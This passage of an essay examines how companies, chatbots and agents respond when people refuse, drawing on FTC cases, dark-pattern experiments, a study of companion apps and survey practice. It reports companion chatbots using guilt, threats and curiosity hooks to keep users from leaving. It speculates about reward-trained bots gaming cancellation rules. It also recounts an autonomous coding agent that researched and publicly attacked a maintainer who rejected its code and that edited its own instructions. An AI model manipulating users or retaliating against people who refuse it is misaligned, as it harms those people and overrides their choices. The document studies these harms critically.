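The FTC has continued to use ROSCA without the new rule. In April 2025, it sued Uber, alleging that cancelling an Uber One subscription could take 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber denied wrongdoing and said that most people could now cancel within 20 seconds. In August 2025, the FTC sued the operator of the gym chain LA Fitness, alleging that members had to print a form and then post it or hand it to a particular employee, who was often available only at limited times. In such cases the FTC mostly objects to the effort that cancelling takes, so a company that asks a customer to reconsider just once, and then cancels the subscription, faces little risk from them.

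In August 2025, the FTC also sued Air AI, which marketed software that it said could hold sales and customer service conversations by phone. The FTC alleged that Air AI misled the entrepreneurs and small businesses who bought its products, with false claims about how much they would earn and refund guarantees that it didn't honour. Some buyers allegedly lost as much as $250,000. The suit didn't concern how the software treated the people who answered its calls, who had to rely on the do-not-call rules.

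### A chatbot that handles cancellations

Suppose a woman subscribes to a video service through its website and later types "please cancel my subscription" to its chatbot. Under the FTC's 2023 proposal, the chatbot could ask once whether she wants to hear about other options. If she said no, it would have to cancel at once. It would also have to cancel if she said "it's too expensive", because she would not have clearly agreed to hear an offer.

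She might also close the window without answering. In Iliad, a customer who left partway through remained a member, but under the proposal her subscription would end, because the company may delay the cancellation only if she agrees. This is perhaps the proposal's greatest advantage, since the company would no longer gain anything from confusing her or tiring her out.

If she says yes, the chatbot can make its offers, and the proposal doesn't specify how many. Suppose it offers her half price and she replies, "No, just cancel it." That looks like a new request to cancel, which her earlier yes doesn't cover, so the chatbot should stop. A company could argue that it is still the same attempt to cancel, and a good rule would leave no room for that argument.

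A chatbot rewarded for keeping subscribers would have an incentive to exploit other gaps in the rules. It could learn to word the question so that more people say yes, such as "Shall I check whether you're owed any savings first?" It could ask why a customer is leaving, which is not obviously an offer or a reason to stay, and use the answer to keep the conversation going. It could treat "I think I'd like to cancel" as a request for advice, so that the duty to cancel never begins. It could also take some customers through the longer route that Amazon's managers considered in 2021, selecting each one by how they write. A regulator could count the pages in Iliad, but it would need thousands of transcripts to notice this.

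The 2024 rule had a simpler safeguard. A company could not make people use a chatbot to cancel if they had not used one to sign up, so this woman could have cancelled on the website. California's button works similarly. If it stays on the screen beside the chat, she can cancel even when the chatbot misunderstands her, whether by mistake or because its training has reinforced misunderstandings that keep people subscribed.

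## Experiments on screens and chatbots that resist a no

Amazon's records could not distinguish Prime members who took a better deal from those who gave up. Experimenters can get closer by making the same offer to randomly chosen groups and making it harder for some groups to decline. If those groups accept more often, the design caused the difference. It is harder to find out whether the design also changed their minds.

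### Names for the obstacles

Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and began collecting examples. Colin Gray and his coauthors later condensed Brignull's categories into five, which *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026) describes. One is nagging. Another, obstruction, makes a task needlessly difficult, as Amazon's cancellation pages did. Sneaking hides or delays information relevant to a decision. Interface interference covers misleading layouts and wording, including *confirmshaming*, which is meant to make people feel guilty about declining. Forced action makes people do something extra to get what they came for.

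In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) used software to search about 11,000 shopping websites for such designs. They found 1,818 examples, which they sorted into seven categories. The software followed the route to the checkout, so it would have missed designs like Iliad, which customers saw only when they tried to cancel.

Nagging, obstruction and confirmshaming weaken a refusal in different ways. A nagging app repeats the request after the person says no, while an obstructive one makes the person work through more pages before the refusal takes effect. Confirmshaming changes what the refusal means, because the person has to agree to an unflattering description of their choice.

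An AI agent can do all of this in ordinary conversation. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria listed 37 dark patterns that apply to chatbots, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*. They looked at general chatbots such as ChatGPT and at companion apps.

### Selling a plan that did not exist

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered nearly 2,000 American adults an identity theft protection plan, free at first and then for a monthly fee. Participants believed their own money was at stake and learned only afterwards that nobody would charge them.

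The first group could simply accept or decline the plan, and 11.3% accepted. The second group saw a mild dark pattern, which let them accept or look at "other options". To decline, they had to choose a statement that they didn't want to protect their data, then give a reason. In this group, 25.8% accepted. The third group saw an aggressive version. Anyone who tried to decline also had to sit through screens about identity theft, with a countdown before they could move on, and then answer a confusingly worded final question. In this group, 41.9% accepted, nearly four times the rate in the first group.

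If 11.3% of people wanted the plan, then more than half of the sign-ups in the mild version, and nearly three-quarters in the aggressive one, came from people who would have declined if declining had been easy.

The extra screens may have persuaded some participants, since they gave reasons to worry about identity theft. But if persuasion were the main explanation, fewer people should have signed up when the plan cost more. Luguri and Strahilevitz quoted some participants a much higher fee than others, and where they used dark patterns, the higher fee made no real difference to how many signed up.

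In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the designs separately. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were especially effective. Loaded wording worked moderately well, and telling people to act now didn't work. The most effective designs therefore confused people or tired them out, without giving them a new reason to buy.

The mild version worked better on less educated participants than on well-educated ones. It provoked little backlash, while the aggressive version made people angry. A company that wanted extra sign-ups without complaints might therefore prefer the mild version, even though the aggressive one gets more of them.

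### People who knew what they wanted

Strahilevitz returned to the subject with a different group, including Kugler, in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, which addresses the sceptics' reply that motivated people can look after themselves. The researchers built a convincing imitation of a service like Netflix and asked more than 1,700 people to sign up as testers, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

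While signing up, each person made six privacy choices, such as whether to allow personalised adverts. Some saw plain screens and others saw dark patterns. One dark pattern was nagging, in which the site repeatedly prompted people to reconsider choices that protected their privacy.

Half of the participants had instructions to protect their privacy as much as possible, so the researchers knew what those people were trying to do. If one of them agreed to tracking, it was because she had missed something or got tired of refusing, not because she had decided that tracking was worth it. Several of the designs still got people to give up more privacy than they otherwise would have, and the instructions did not protect a large share of those who had them.

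A researcher's instruction motivates people less than real worry about their own data, so people with something to lose might keep refusing for longer. But people who have just been told to be careful are probably more alert than someone signing up to watch a film on a Friday night.

Strahilevitz and other colleagues are now studying whether California's privacy regulations have made dark patterns rarer. They have found that the regulations are working, but also that companies are developing designs the regulators didn't anticipate.

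### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai let people talk to an AI character as a friend, partner or confidant. Most earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they gain when people keep talking. A person who says goodbye is refusing to continue, though usually only with that conversation. Anything the chatbot then writes to keep the person there is a retention attempt.

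In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured how often people say goodbye to a chatbot rather than just closing the app. They searched old conversations for 60 common farewells, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". Farewells appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that dates from 2008, 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% of those in an earlier experiment on loneliness. They were more common in longer conversations, and some groups of long conversations had rates above 50%.

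De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette, in *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), that a farewell gives the app "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave". Someone who closes the window without saying goodbye never sees this kind of attempt to keep them there, so the tactic reaches people who treat the chatbot with some courtesy and have often talked to it for longer.

### Two hundred farewells to each of six apps

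De Freitas and his coauthors then audited six popular apps and collected 200 replies to farewells from each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the authors read the replies and nearly always agreed about which ones were manipulative. Although the abstract describes these as "real farewells", only the chatbots' replies were real, because no person was trying to leave.

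Leaving out Flourish, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish had none in 200 replies, and including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

| Tactic | Example | Share of the manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
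| Implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today" | 16% |
| Writing as if the user can't leave without permission | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carrying on with the previous topic | 3% |

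The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The 37.4% covers a wide range of behaviour. It includes remarks like "You're leaving already?", which a host might say to a departing guest, and De Freitas and colleagues didn't measure how often human friends say such things. The tactics hardest to excuse, claiming to be hurt and refusing permission to leave, together appeared in at most 13% of the replies from the five apps. That is still a lot after four exchanges, when the user was practically a stranger.

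Flourish shows that an app can offer companionship and still let people leave. It also differs from the other apps in being a public benefit corporation focused on mental health, and it sold no premium extras at the time. One app isn't enough to tell which of these differences matters. Chai carries advertising, which rewards longer sessions, but its rate was still much lower than that of PolyBuzz or Talkie, so a company's source of income doesn't fully explain the differences between apps.

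### What people did after the goodbye

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could then click a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The last column of the table comes from that experiment.

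| Reply to the farewell | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Intent to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Refusing permission to leave | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Leaving would hurt the chatbot | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

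Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The headline figure of "up to 14x" refers to the increase in the average number of messages after the hint, from 0.23 to 3.60. People stayed for between three and four short messages and 82 seconds. That is little time for one person, but a million such goodbyes would add about 23,000 hours of use to an app.

The hint had a built-in advantage because Jessie wrote, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing", and then stopped, so anyone who wanted to hear it had to send another message. The participants also said goodbye only because the researchers had told them to. Some may have been happy to go on talking, whereas someone late for work would presumably be harder to delay.

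De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations in which people sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol." An app that measured engagement by counting messages would record these repeated refusals as a success. A chatbot trained on that measure would learn to make people refuse more than once.

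### Politeness to a machine

In 42.8% of the same conversations, people replied politely. One person reassured Jessie that it had "been more than enough". Another offered to talk again after eight that evening, just after Jessie had written that it grabbed their arm. They all knew Jessie was an AI, so politeness doesn't seem to depend on mistaking the chatbot for a person.

Psychologists have found a similar reluctance to refuse other people. Vanessa Bohns and her colleagues have repeatedly sent participants to ask strangers for favours, and the strangers agree much more often than the participants predict. Bohns thinks this is because the people asking underestimate how awkward it is to say no to someone's face. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, Sommers and Bohns (2019) asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over to be searched. Nearly everyone did,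 although most people who only imagined the request thought that a reasonable person would refuse.

A written request carries less of this pressure. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2017) found that strangers were far more likely to agree to fill in a survey when asked face to face than when asked by email. This suggests that a text chatbot should be easy to refuse, which makes the politeness towards Jessie more striking. An outreach agent that phones people in a fluent human voice may be harder to refuse than an email or a chatbot, though these experiments didn't test one.

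This research also affects how a company should interpret a high conversion rate. If many people agree because refusing is unpleasant, the rate partly measures how unpleasant the agent makes refusing.

### Curiosity and anger

After the conversation, participants rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Angrier participants tended to send more messages and use more words, but they didn't stay longer, which fits with sending a quick retort and leaving. More curious participants tended to stay longer after the hint. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why anyone stayed. These links are weaker evidence than the differences in the table, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but could only ask about feelings afterwards.

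De Freitas and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,160 people and only two replies, the neutral goodbye and the hint. People expected to enjoy continuing about equally after either reply, with ratings of 56 to 58 out of 100. The hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68. It worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so its effect doesn't seem to depend on an established bond.

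The best defence of the hint is that someone who stays out of curiosity has arguably changed their mind about leaving. But the hint differs from a friend's "one more thing", which does us no wrong, because the friend already has the thing in mind. Jessie's line was a fixed piece of text, and the language model composed what came next only after the person replied, so the person stayed to hear something that did not yet exist.

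### The tactic that draws no complaint

The experiment with the imaginary app shows that a company might lose little by using the hint, which was the most effective tactic with chatbots. People who read it were no more likely to say they would quit the app or criticise it to others than people who read a neutral goodbye. The reply that refused permission to leave raised intent to quit from 46 to 74, and the one that claimed to be hurt raised it to 70. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, aggressive dark patterns also provoked more backlash than mild ones, but there the aggressive version worked best.

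People rated the company's legal liability at 76 out of 100 for both of the forceful replies, but they also gave 58 to a chatbot that had only said, "Okay. That's all for now," so it is unclear what they thought the company might be liable for. When asked more directly whether the company deserved to be sued, they gave average ratings of 17 for the neutral goodbye, 37 for refusing permission to leave and 31 for claiming to be hurt. The hint again made no difference. These are the opinions of ordinary people who imagined using an app, so they are weak evidence of what a court would decide or how many users would really quit.

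An updated abstract in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) adds that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they think the chatbot is trying to manipulate them. That awareness would be a useful defence, but De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at noticing manipulation when the chatbot uses this tactic. Karpas also reports that most US state bills on chatbots focus on transparency, such as regular reminders that the user is talking to a machine, which the participants in these experiments already knew.

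Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for how long people stay and penalises it for each complaint or cancellation. Judging by these results, the chatbot would learn to stop pretending to grab people by the arm and start hinting at selfies it could show them. Complaints would fall, and people would stay even longer than before.

### Leaving someone who says they need you

An experiment with a stranger called Jessie can't show what happens after months of attachment. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions at around ages 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats.

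One woman told her companion on Character.ai that she wanted to break up, and it replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the reply scared her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. Another woman decided to delete Replika once her exams were over. The farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything", she said, and she wondered whether to keep the app. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

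Other people refused something within the relationship and had no more success. One woman told her companion chatbot that she didn't like how it turned every topic towards sex. They argued, and the chatbot kept doing it. She had refused one specific thing and wanted to keep talking about others, but she could enforce her refusal only by leaving.

Some of the behaviour was gentler. One man's companion would tell him to enjoy his day at school and say that it wanted to hear about it in the evening, which accepts the goodbye and still invites him back, much as a partner would. But when he once mentioned that he was tired of studying, the companion answered that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He had asked for sympathy but then had to reassure the companion.

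Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their experiences online, so the 16 participants may have had more dramatic relationships than most users. Their accounts can't show how often companions behave like this, but they suggest that the experiments may understate the influence of guilt, which had no measurable effect on people who had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. De Freitas and colleagues raise the same possibility.

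*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, recommends that designers let conversations end naturally and keep the chatbot from expressing jealousy, neediness or distress when someone leaves. Following this advice would rule out most of the tactics in the audit.

### Where the tactics come from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps learned these replies by training on users who tried to leave. Their audit used fresh accounts or new conversations, so the chatbots had not learned the replies from the person they were talking to. They could still have learned them from millions of earlier users, or a developer could have written them into the instructions.

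The replies could also come from the characters the chatbots were playing. The researchers chose popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, where users write many of the characters. The companion that threatened suicide was one of these, based on a character with a mental illness from a book that the woman hadn't read. A language model that plays a possessive boyfriend convincingly will object when his girlfriend leaves, even if nobody has rewarded it for keeping her, because its training data includes many such scenes from fiction.

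At least one of the companies, Chai, has trained on engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes how its researchers used people's behaviour to train a model that picks between possible replies, which made conversations up to 70% longer. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps. Its system may have kept people talking in other ways, or may have changed by the time of the audit.

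The remedy depends on the cause. If the tactics come from a character's description, a developer can rewrite the description or add an instruction to accept goodbyes. If they come from a reward for longer conversations, that instruction would work against the training, and the chatbot might find a subtler way to delay people. A company could identify the cause by sending its model the same farewells before and after training it on engagement.

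## A coding agent that attacked the person who rejected its work

Sales agents and companion chatbots usually respond to a refusal by trying to win the person over or delay them. In February 2026, an AI coding agent called MJ Rathbun instead published an attack on the volunteer who had rejected its work.

The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. People download it about 130 million times a month. Anyone can propose a change to its code by opening a *pull request* on GitHub. A maintainer then merges the change, asks for improvements or closes the request. Coding agents had been sending matplotlib a lot of poor code. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers therefore required every new contribution to have a human behind it who could show that they understood the code.

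### From a closed request to an attack

The agent's task was to replace a slow function with faster ones. According to *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it began with a script that replaced all 52 uses of the function in 20 files, and the automated checks failed almost immediately. It then limited the change to three places where it judged the replacement safe, and reported a 36% saving in time.

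Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. He had found the speed-up, measured it and written it up himself as a "good first issue", the label open-source projects use for easy tasks for newcomers. He says this took him longer than making the change would have.

The agent's log of what happened next, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), lists the closure under "Obstacle encountered". Under "Research the target", the agent searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found that matplotlib had accepted at least seven similar improvements from him. The log also records, under "Counterattack", that the agent wrote a "scathing" blog post and linked to it from the closed request. In the post, which was about 1,100 words long, the agent accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. He says the agent also presented invented details as fact and used personal information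 from elsewhere on the web.

In the GitHub thread, Shambaugh explained why the project reserves such tasks and said the agent should have asked for clarification. He wrote that its personal attacks would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held off. The agent posted an apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, in which it gave "review burden, community goals, and trust" as good reasons for a project to set limits. Shambaugh had given almost the same list in the thread, so the apology is weak evidence that the agent would treat the next maintainer differently. The agent left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

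The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full thread. Ars Technica then published a story with quotes attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up, and withdrew it the same day (404 Media, *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*).

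### What the operator had told it

The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people give an AI agent its own accounts and leave it to work unattended. The agent's operator came forward anonymously later that month. Shambaugh published the operator's statement in a post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces.

The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had orders to find bugs, fix them, open pull requests and blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

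The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted, and claimed to have answered the complaints only with "you should act more professional". The statement also says "I did tell it what to say", but that looks like a slip for "did not", since the lines around it are denials. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

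The operator also released the agent's instructions, a file in plain English called SOUL.md. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to stand down when it is right or let humans or other AIs "bully or intimidate" it. "The Only Real Rule" is not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else is "fair game".

The file doesn't cover what to do when somebody says no. An agent following it has to decide whether a closed request is a decision it should accept or an attempt to intimidate it, and the file encourages the second reading. The attack also broke the file's only real rule, as most people would understand that rule, so a general instruction to be decent wasn't enough.

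The agent could edit this file itself. The operator did not know when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech first appeared, so the agent may have written some of the instructions that provoked its attack.

### How far the agent acted alone

According to Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, GitHub's records show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept that up by hand. But the operator could have sent the agent a message at any point, and nobody else has seen the full logs.

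Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person pretended to be an AI. His estimates rest partly on the word of the anonymous operator, who has an obvious reason to play down their own part.

Before the operator came forward, Gizmodo's *It’s Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that a careless person had probably directed the agent to produce overblown blog posts, citing a template on the agent's blog with gaps for the day's topic and "key insight". The operator's account partly supports this, since the agent did have orders to blog. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such posts on its own, but also noted how easily a person could have prompted it.

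Shambaugh thinks it hardly matters whether the operator ordered the attack, because personal attacks are now easy to produce either way. That seems right about the danger to maintainers, but the difference matters to anyone designing agents. If the operator ordered the attack, an agent would need to respect outsiders' refusals even when its operator tells it not to. If nobody ordered it, a boastful character description and a lack of supervision were enough to make ordinary language models retaliate. In either case, there is no sign that anyone had trained the agent to get past refusals. It may simply have produced the kind of post that people write when they feel unfairly rejected, which must have been common in its training data.

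### "Judge the code, not the coder"

The agent made this respectable argument when it linked to its post. A function's speed doesn't depend on who wrote it, and some academic journals hide authors' names from reviewers for much the same reason. The agent also complained that matplotlib was inconsistent, because it had accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh but closed the agent's 36% one.

But the task existed to teach a newcomer. Shambaugh could have made the change himself in less time than he spent describing it, so merging a version that taught nobody would have wasted his effort. Maintainers also have to review whatever people send them, and agents can write code much faster than volunteers can read it. The agent's first version replaced everything and failed the checks, which shows why the maintainers wanted a human who understood each change.

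After further discussion, the maintainers also decided against the code on its merits, because the gain was too fragile and depended too much on the machine running it. A reader of Shambaugh's blog objected that he could have avoided the affair by giving that reason at the start. That may be true, but an agent that accepts a refusal only when it comes with a technical reason is deciding for itself which refusals count.

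The refusal also covered only one task. The general policy still allowed code from an AI if a human understood it and took part. The operator could have studied the agent's next change, learned to explain it and submitted it for a task that wasn't reserved for beginners.

### Appeal, criticism and pressure

The man who turned down a gym membership was deciding about his own money, while Shambaugh was deciding on behalf of a shared project. People in that position owe others some consistency and an explanation, so it is fair to challenge them. The agent could have appealed by asking for an explanation in the thread or by going to the other maintainers. In its log, it mentioned appealing to the maintainers, but only as something to consider later if the "gatekeeping" continued. An appeal gives reasons to the people who can change the decision and leaves them free to refuse again with few consequences.

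Public criticism of the policy would also have been legitimate. Programmers disagree about how open-source projects should treat AI, and maintainers don't control what others write about them. Shambaugh asked AI agents to stop contacting the maintainers to comment on their AI policy. He was refusing further requests as well as the code, but that refusal doesn't cover an article written for other readers. Even naming him could have been fair, since a maintainer of such widely used software has some power and people may question how he uses it.

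The agent went further and put pressure on Shambaugh personally. It speculated about his motives, dug into his life and posted the result where his colleagues would see it. One way to recognise pressure is to ask what he would have gained by giving in. If the agent had addressed a concern about the code, merging it would have improved matplotlib, whereas giving in to the attack would have given him some peace however bad the code was. Willison quotes Shambaugh's summary that an AI "attempted to bully its way into your software".

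Retaliation differs from repeated asking because it penalises a person for saying no. Suppose a maintainer needs an hour to review and merge an unwanted change and two minutes to close it. If one refusal in eight provokes an attack that takes eight hours to deal with, refusing takes 62 minutes on average, slightly longer than merging. These figures are invented, but Shambaugh did spend hours on the day of the attack drafting his first public response, while the agent could produce another post with almost no effort. An attack can work even if its target never gives in, because other maintainers read about it and may start accepting code they would rather refuse.

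Shambaugh was also unusually well prepared. He knew he was dealing with an AI, understood how OpenClaw worked and had already removed his personal information from data brokers. "The next thousand people won't be ready," he wrote.

The law gave him no simple way to enforce his refusal. Do-not-call rules cover sales calls, and a defamation suit would have required him to find out whom to sue. He has called for rules that identify AI agents and make their operators traceable and liable. The Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine tentatively suggests that its profession would quickly identify and discipline anyone who used agents to write or sit its exams, but an open-source project has no such power over strangers who submit work.

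The operator could have switched the agent off, but left it running for six days after the attack. The agent omitted this option when it commented on responsibility, arguing that an operator can do little to correct an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its instructions.

### Agents that act for consumers

Few people maintain software, but many more could face this problem through personal agents, which run errands and deal with companies for a user. These agents may send emails or make purchases through accounts the user connects.

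Suppose a user wants a place in a full gym class, and the agent finds a way to remove a stranger from the waiting list. Everyone on the list has been told to wait, and their order on it decides who gets a place first. An agent told only to get its user a place has reason to treat the people ahead as obstacles, even though they haven't refused it anything and may never learn why they lost their turn.

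A personal agent could also keep phoning a call centre to find a clerk who will grant a refund that the company's rules don't allow. If each call has a 3% chance of success, three calls a day for a week give the agent about a 47% chance of getting the refund. This assumes the calls are independent, which is more plausible here than when a gym keeps ringing the same man, because each call may reach a different clerk who has never refused this customer.

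Customers have good reasons to want such an agent. Companies have worn people down for years with long cancellation processes, and software that can keep calling makes the contest more even. If the company owes the refund, ringing again is only asking for what is due. A large company can also put its own AI on the phones, but a village hall that relies on one volunteer can't, and no do-not-call list protects her from other people's agents.

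When a clerk refuses a refund, the decision is usually the company's, so an agent may fairly take the dispute to a manager, a regulator or a small claims court. It should not look up the clerk's name and write about her. Some developers' published rules ask their models to be considerate to people other than the user, but an agent rewarded only for satisfying its user would be unlikely to learn this, because the user sees the refund and not how the dispute affected the clerk.

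## The case for asking again: surveys and health reminders

Survey interviewers often go back to people who have refused to take part. They call this *refusal conversion*, and researchers have studied and debated it for decades. Persistence is easier to defend for a survey than for a gym, because an interviewer usually has nothing to sell and the results may inform public policy.

### People a survey can't replace

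If one person turns the gym down, it can ring somebody else. A survey of randomly chosen people can't simply swap in someone more willing, because its results are only reliable if those who answer resemble those who don't. The error in an average is

share who don't answer × (average among those who answer − average among those who don't)

Suppose 60% of a sample answer a question about voting, and 70% of them voted, compared with 50% of the people who didn't answer. The survey's figure is 70% and the true figure is 62%, an error of 8 points (0.4 × 20). Now suppose interviewers persuade another 5% of the sample to answer. The survey's figure falls to about 68.5% if only half of these people voted, but stays at 70% if 70% of them did, even though more people have answered.

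Survey refusals have become much more common. Researchers once often got one refusal for every one or two completed interviews, but by 2014 three or more refusals per completed interview were commonplace, according to *Current Knowledge and Considerations Regarding Survey Refusals*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) by Dutwin, Loft and colleagues (2014).

### How interviewers go back

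The European Social Survey (2018), which interviews people at home in many countries, advises waiting two or three weeks after a refusal and then sending a different, experienced interviewer. The person may have been busy or in a bad mood the first time, or may not have liked the first interviewer. A persuasive letter or a payment may also help. Data protection laws restrict these second attempts in some countries.

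Researchers treat hard and soft refusals differently. Dutwin and colleagues class a refusal as hard if the person asks to come off the list, says "do not call me again" or threatens legal action, and they recommend never contacting that person again. They suggest that people who become visibly angry probably belong in the same group. Soft refusals include being too busy, doubting that the survey is useful or having no interest in its topic. "I'm not interested" can therefore count as a soft refusal in a survey, even though it was the phrase that most often made telesales staff give up in the stopping study.

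The European Social Survey also wants interviewers to leave before a refusal becomes definite. They should avoid questions that invite a no, such as "can you spare a few minutes?", and if the moment looks bad, apologise and promise to come back. This preserves the chance to ask again, much as a sales agent does when it hangs up just before hearing "stop calling me". Leaving early spares people an argument on the doorstep, but it also keeps them from giving a final refusal.

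Many people who refuse at first agree later. The figures below for phone surveys come from Dutwin and colleagues. Those for the two British studies come from *Evaluating the immediate and longer term impact of a refusal conversion strategy* (Calderwood, Plewis and colleagues, 2016), and those for the Swiss study come from *Refusal conversion* (Voorpostel, 2019).

| Survey | Share of refusers approached again | Share of those who then took part |
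|---|---|---|
| Landline phone surveys | Varies | Typically 10–30% |
| British Household Panel Survey, ten rounds | 36% | 37% |
| UK Millennium Cohort Study, 2008 | 76% | 23% |
| Swiss Household Panel, 2005–2015 | About 80% | 19–61%, depending on the year |

These rates depend heavily on which refusers the interviewers go back to. Interviewers for the British panel went back to about a third of refusers and persuaded 13% of all refusers, while those for the cohort study went back to three-quarters and persuaded 17%. The last three surveys also follow the same households for years, so most of these people had taken part before. A stranger who refuses a cold call would probably be harder to persuade.

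### What a second visit achieves

Field staff tend to go back to the people who seem most likely to agree, which makes it hard to measure the effect of going back. Calderwood and colleagues avoided this problem in the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows more than 19,000 British children born around 2000. They randomly assigned families to two groups before the 2008 interviews. In one group, interviewers went back to 610 of the 803 families who refused, and 139 families then took part. The families they didn't go back to were mainly hard refusals. In the other group, interviewers went back to almost none of the families who refused.

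The second visits made the sample more representative in voting and housing tenure, two of the seven characteristics the researchers checked. On four others, including education and employment, the families who changed their minds resembled those who had agreed at once and differed from those who kept refusing. Only 72% of the converted families completed every part of the survey they were eligible for, compared with 87% of the others, and each converted interview cost more than three times as much.

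Four years later, the study invited the families to its next round. Of the refusers whom interviewers had pursued in 2008, 34.0% took part, compared with 33.6% of those they had left alone. This is good evidence that a refusal can be temporary, but also that waiting can work as well as persisting.

Evidence from other surveys is also mixed. Dutwin and colleagues found that converted refusers leave more questions unanswered, but their answers were no less accurate in three studies that could check them against records. Including converted refusers generally changes a survey's overall results very little. One American phone study found that interviews with them cost about a third as much as others. This is plausible because a refusal at least confirms that the number reaches a household.

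Ethics and accuracy conflict here. The European Social Survey advises that concentrating on soft refusals is the best way to raise the response rate, but typically won't reduce bias and may increase it. The people who would most improve the sample may be those who refused firmly, whom interviewers have the least right to approach again.

### What survey researchers may do

Dutwin and colleagues consider defining a hard refusal as one where the chance of an interview is close to zero. Under that definition, a refusal would matter only as information about what the person will do. But they put people's rights first and recommend leaving someone alone if it is unclear how firmly they refused. They also advise against trying again after a second refusal, and don't support pursuing a fully informed person who has clearly said no. They want every survey firm to keep its own do-not-call list, even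 though the US rules on sales calls don't cover surveys.

AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to let people decide without coercion whether to take part, and bans selling or fundraising under the guise of research. When researchers publish results, they must disclose any attempts to persuade people who had refused, any use of AI in interviewing and the instructions they gave to chatbots. Outreach companies rarely have to publish anything like this.

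University ethics boards, which approve research involving people, also limit how researchers contact them. The University of Utah IRB's *Recruitment Methods* (2026) says a reasonable plan may include one reminder, and it generally bars cold-calling. The Medical University of South Carolina has usually limited researchers to three attempts, because more could look like harassment. Both policies mainly cover people who haven't replied, so they don't give researchers general permission to keep asking someone who has said no.

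AAPOR's guidance for ethics boards, *Institutional Review Boards*, maintains that there is no evidence that people feel coerced into surveys, and points out that many refuse. Those refusals show that people can say no, but they don't show how people felt when they gave in at the second visit. The European Social Survey lists dislike of saying no to a favour among the reasons people take part.

### A patient who isn't in the mood

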